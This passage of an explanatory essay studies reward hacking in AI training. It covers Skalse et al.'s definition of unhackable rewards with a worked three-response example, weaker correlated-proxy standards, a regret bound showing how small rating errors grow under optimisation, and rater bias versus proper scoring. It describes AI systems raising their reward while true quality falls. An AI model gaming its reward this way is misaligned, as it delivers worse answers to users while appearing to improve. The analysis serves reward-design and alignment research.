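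A designer needs some estimate of manipulation costs, but a rough one may be enough. In the 2020 paper's simulations, one robust rule used cost estimates that were double the true values and ignored links between behaviours. Its squared error after manipulation was 10.8, compared with 1.9 for a rule with the right costs and 3,961 for ordinary regression. The online appendix of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) compares costs measured in the experiment with those taken from a survey. For income, the predicted error under disclosure was $3.88 for the standard rule, $3.64 with survey costs and $3.59 with measured costs. For intelligence, the three rules were within 2 cents of each other.

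A developer could estimate how hard each part of a reward is for a language model to manipulate by training copies of the model on one part at a time and measuring how quickly that part's score rises without any improvement in the answers. This would reveal only the manipulations that occurred in those training runs.

### Why no useful reward resists everything

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a reward *unhackable* if it can never rise while true quality falls, and shows that this condition is very strict. If a system may follow any policy, including random mixtures of responses, a reward that isn't constant can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true quality does.

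Suppose three responses have true values of 10, 5 and 0, and a reward scores them 10, 6 and 0. The reward ranks them correctly and is off by only one point, on the middle response. A system that gives the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time has an expected true value and an expected reward of 5.5. If it switches to always giving the middle response, its reward rises to 6 but its true value falls to 5.

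The general proof uses the same idea. Expected reward and expected true value are both weighted sums of how often the system takes each action. Unless the two sums always rise and fall together, some small change in these frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and a system that can follow any policy can make that change.

Useful unhackable rewards exist when the set of policies is limited. If the system in the example had to choose one response and always give it, a higher reward would always mean a higher true value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result to say that, for any finite set of policies whose action frequencies don't all lie on one line, there is an unhackable reward that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. The paper finds no such exception for systems that plan with an inaccurate model of the world.

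Proper rewards don't satisfy the strict condition either, because properness rules out gains from misreporting but not from misdirected effort. A reviewer could raise a proper score by studying minor points on the instructor's list while neglecting a serious flaw that isn't on it. Anyone who claims that a reward resists manipulation should therefore say which manipulations they mean. Passing a set of tests, such as the ones the language-model judges mostly failed, is evidence of resistance only to the tricks tested.

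The strict condition also counts harmless cases as failures. In the example with three responses, training that fully maximises the reward ends at the best response, even though the reward misjudges some intermediate steps. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes a weaker standard. Given a base policy on which the reward correlates with true quality, reward hacking occurs only when optimising the reward produces a policy with lower true quality than the base policy. In one of its examples, a driving policy did worse than typical human drivers on the true objective. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, its repaired rewards meet this weaker standard.

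Improving a system over its starting point isn't enough to justify a reward, because the improvement could be slight and the system could still be far worse than one trained on a better reward.

### How a small rating error becomes a large loss

The correlation in that definition holds only on the base policy, and training can move the system to responses where the reward is badly wrong. The resulting loss of quality, called *regret*, is the true value of the best available policy minus that of the trained policy.

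Suppose one response in a thousand has a true value of 2, but the reward scores it at 9. The reward scores all other responses correctly, and the best of them has a true value of 8. The average squared error is 0.001 × 7² = 0.049, so the reward looks excellent by this measure. But a system that maximises this reward always writes one of the overrated responses, so its regret is 8 − 2 = 6.

A simple bound shows what makes this possible. Let L be the reward's squared error on the original responses, and suppose that neither the trained policy nor the best policy makes any response more than C times as common as it was. Each policy's squared error is then at most C × L, so the reward misjudges each policy's average value by at most √(C × L). The trained policy has at least as high a reward as the best one, so

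regret ≤ 2√(C × L).

In the example, C can be 1,000, and the bound is 14. If a penalty stopped training from making any response more than four times as common, the bound would be 0.9. Small rating errors are therefore reassuring only if training stays close to the data. If L falls tenfold but harder training raises C a hundredfold, the bound roughly triples.

This is a reason not to compare a constrained reward with a free one by L alone. A constraint may add error on common responses, where error does limited harm, and remove error on rare responses that training would otherwise make common. Measuring the benefit requires training a system on each reward and judging the quality of its responses by something other than those rewards.

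### When the raters are wrong

Squared error against raters is also a good measure only if the raters' averages are the right target. Averaging enough ratings cancels out random noise, but it doesn't remove a bias the raters share, such as disliking admitted ignorance more than its harm to users justifies.

Let v be the table of what each report is truly worth to users, and suppose v is proper, meaning that an ignorant guess is worth no more to them than an admission of ignorance. The Pythagorean inequality for convex sets then implies that

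distance from raters to v ≥ distance from raters to the nearest proper table + distance from that table to v,

where all the distances are squared. The nearest proper table is therefore closer to the true values than the raters' own averages are, and its advantage is at least as large as the apparent cost of the constraint.

For example, suppose the invented raters judge verdicts correctly but should have given silence 7 instead of 4. Their averages are then 3.60 squared points from the true values, while the nearest proper table is only 1.69 away. The constraint appears to add 1.91 to the error when the developer measures against the raters, but it reduces the error against the true values by 1.91. The developer doesn't need to know where the raters are biased to get this reduction, only that the true values are proper.

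The assumption can fail. Someone choosing a film may prefer even an ignorant guess to no answer. If the raters' scores of 8, 3 and 4 reflect what such a user gains, the constraint loses the full 1.91. Even then, a guess with an honest statement of confidence would usually serve the user better, but a table with only three reports doesn't allow one.

Ratings of single responses can't settle which case applies, because those ratings are themselves in doubt. Outcomes can help. In one case, a proper rule's ranking of students matched their course grades more closely than the instructor's own marks did. Developers could also ask raters to judge policies instead of single answers, since participants in the refusal experiment approved of refusing in general even though they gave single refusals low marks. If raters also prefer a system that admits ignorance after they have used it for some time,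 then some of the agreement an honest reward loses was agreement with a bias.
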